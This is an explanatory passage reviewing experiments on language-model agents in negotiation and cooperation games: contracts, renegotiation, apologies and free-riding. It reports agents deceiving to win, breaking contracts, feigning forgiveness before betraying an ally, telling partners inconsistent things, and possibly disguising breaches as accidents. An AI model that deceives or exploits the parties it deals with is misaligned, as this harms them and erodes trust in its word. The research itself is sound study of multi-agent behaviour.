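In one experiment, researchers barred one agent from negotiating while the others could still form alliances. Being left out hurt that agent, whose win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 per cent, but the experiment did not test whether talking made the group as a whole better off.

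O'Neill and colleagues also tried changing agents' instructions:

| Instruction | Games won | Negotiations involving deception | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |
| Demand better terms | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 7.4% | 77.0% |

Deception helped agents win because the other agents kept making deals. Agents that stuck with one partner were the most honest and won the fewest games, although that drop in wins could be due to chance. Developers who trained agents only to win would reward them for deceiving others. The other agents could learn to be more suspicious, but then honest agents would also find it harder to make deals. Soto had this kind of contest in mind when he compared bargaining agents to a Go program playing a copy of itself.

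Newer models have surpassed the six models in this study. They may spot lies more easily, but they will still have a reason to lie in a game with one winner.

### When reasoning reveals a reason not to cooperate

Better reasoning can also help an agent notice that it would gain by not cooperating. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a game about sharing money, and cooperated less in each than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models tended to free-ride on others' contributions in public goods games. Newer models are more capable than those in both studies, but they face the same incentive to free-ride because it comes from the payoffs.

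A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the small model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when shown one earlier round, but only 25 per cent when shown 80. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated every time, however many rounds they were shown. None of these agents reasoned before choosing, so longer memory can have this effect even without deliberate calculation.

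Talk can make free-riding more profitable, as it did for the deceptive agents in a shared-resource game run by Tirapongprasert and colleagues. The agents shared a supply of apples that ran down unless enough of them spent their turns cleaning. Talk also harmed a group without a deceiver. Three ordinary agents and one instructed to be benevolent agreed to clean so much that they left apples unpicked, which reduced the group's total payoff from 9.38 without talk to 8.38 with it. A better model could correct the excess cleaning, but a free-rider would still gain by exploiting the agents that clean.

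A written agreement does not necessarily make agents cooperate. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents broke contracts when it suited them, even though keeping the contracts would have secured the benefits of trade. They also negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple rule that gradually made concessions. In *CoopEval* (2026), one well-designed proposal was often enough to get all the agents to cooperate, especially when the proposal was for a contract. But GPT-5.2 often defected in the first round of two of the games, even when the same players would meet again. Agents may therefore have found it easier to recognise a good agreement than to cooperate without one.

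### When a buyer can reopen the contract

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested renegotiation with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent models in any of these experiments. The models played a seller and a buyer. The seller can spend 8 to adapt a product for the buyer, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. Without a contract, the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the 8 and then offer almost nothing. Because nobody else wants the product, the seller's best choice is to accept. A seller who foresees this will not adapt the product.

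A contract can protect the seller by giving the buyer an option to buy at 15 and ruling out any other sale. The buyer will then pay 15 for the adapted product but will not buy the original one, so the seller earns 7 by adapting the product. The protection disappears if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer.

As this reasoning predicts, agents playing the seller adapted the product in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 288 with the renegotiable one. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, people playing the seller invested in 67.2 per cent of pairs with a renegotiable option and 41.5 per cent of pairs without a contract. Naming 15 as a non-binding reference price did not lead any of the agents to invest.

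Removing the instruction to maximise profit made almost no difference. When Yao and colleagues changed the option price so that adapting the product looked attractive but would reduce the seller's profit, only one of 185 sellers adapted it. The agents therefore seem to have worked out what each choice would earn, rather than just investing whenever the price was higher than the cost.

At a price of 15, a buyer would still prefer the renegotiable option, because it can get the original product for almost nothing and gain about 10, while the strict option gives it only 22 − 15 = 7. If the strict option were priced at 11, the seller would earn 3 instead of about nothing, and the buyer would gain 11 instead of about 10. Both would therefore do better if they could rule out renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin found the same difficulty in repeated games.

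More capable agents would still need a way to make the contract binding, or a reason to care about their reputations, because reasoning more carefully about the same game would not solve this problem. The agents met only once and could not send free-form messages, so the experiment does not show whether a buyer's promise to pay a fair price would have persuaded the seller.

### Whether agents forgive after a breach

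An agent that has been cheated has to decide whether to believe an apology. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents what had supposedly happened in a round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model. The table shows how often the agents cooperated after one had exploited the other and apologised.

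| Model | Agent that had defected | Agent it had exploited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

After exploiting a partner and apologising, GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents almost always cooperated, but the partner was often unwilling to risk cooperating again. When both agents in a GPT-5.5 or Gemini pair had defected, they almost always apologised and returned to cooperation. A pair can coordinate on a return to cooperation more easily when neither agent has just gained at the other's expense.

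After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated less often if it had apologised (49 per cent of the time) than if it had not (94 per cent). Some of the other failures came from confusion. In one exchange, a Claude agent described the defecting option as cooperation and suggested that both agents choose it. A more careful model could avoid that mistake, but more care might not stop an agent from apologising in order to exploit its partner again.

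In a second experiment, an agent could back up its apology by taking on some of the other agent's penalty. After exploiting a partner, GPT-5.5 agents did this in 29 of 30 cases, and both agents cooperated every time. Mistral agents offered compensation in all 30 cases, but both agents cooperated only once. Claude pairs returned to mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 cases with compensation and 9 of 16 without it. Because the agents chose whether to offer compensation, these comparisons do not show its effect.

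Forgiveness can also follow a change in behaviour. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the researchers made an agent's opponent overproduce in one round of a market game, and the agent increased its own output in response. When the opponent then cut its output sharply, at a cost to itself, the agent returned to its cooperative level. The authors call the cut an apology, but it was an action and so harder to fake than a verbal apology.

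An agent may also pretend to forgive. O'Neill and colleagues describe a game in which one agent, Blue, betrayed its ally Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, rebuilt the alliance, used Blue's troops, and then attacked Blue to win. They do not report how often betrayed agents reconciled with their betrayers, so this game may be unusual.

The coding agents in *SCARCE* (2026), which had to share scarce resources, reopened settled deals even without a breach when they learned something new, such as that an agreed time slot would not work. Some agents also told different partners inconsistent things, which kept those partners from coordinating with each other. Renegotiation helps when circumstances change, but agents that can renegotiate in private may also use it to mislead.

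No published experiment appears to have had language-model agents make an agreement, break it, negotiate a new one and then play long enough to show whether easy forgiveness encourages further cheating. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, from August 2026, still lists renegotiation as future work. The pairs in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiments made only one choice after the apology. Tirapongprasert and colleagues came closer with a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, ordinary agents mostly behaved like strict retaliators, and with messages they played more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat. But many of the defections they forgave were accidents caused by the software, and the study's model, Gemma 3 12B, is small and has been surpassed by many others. A stronger agent might be better both at telling accidents from deliberate breaches and at disguising its own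 breaches as accidents.
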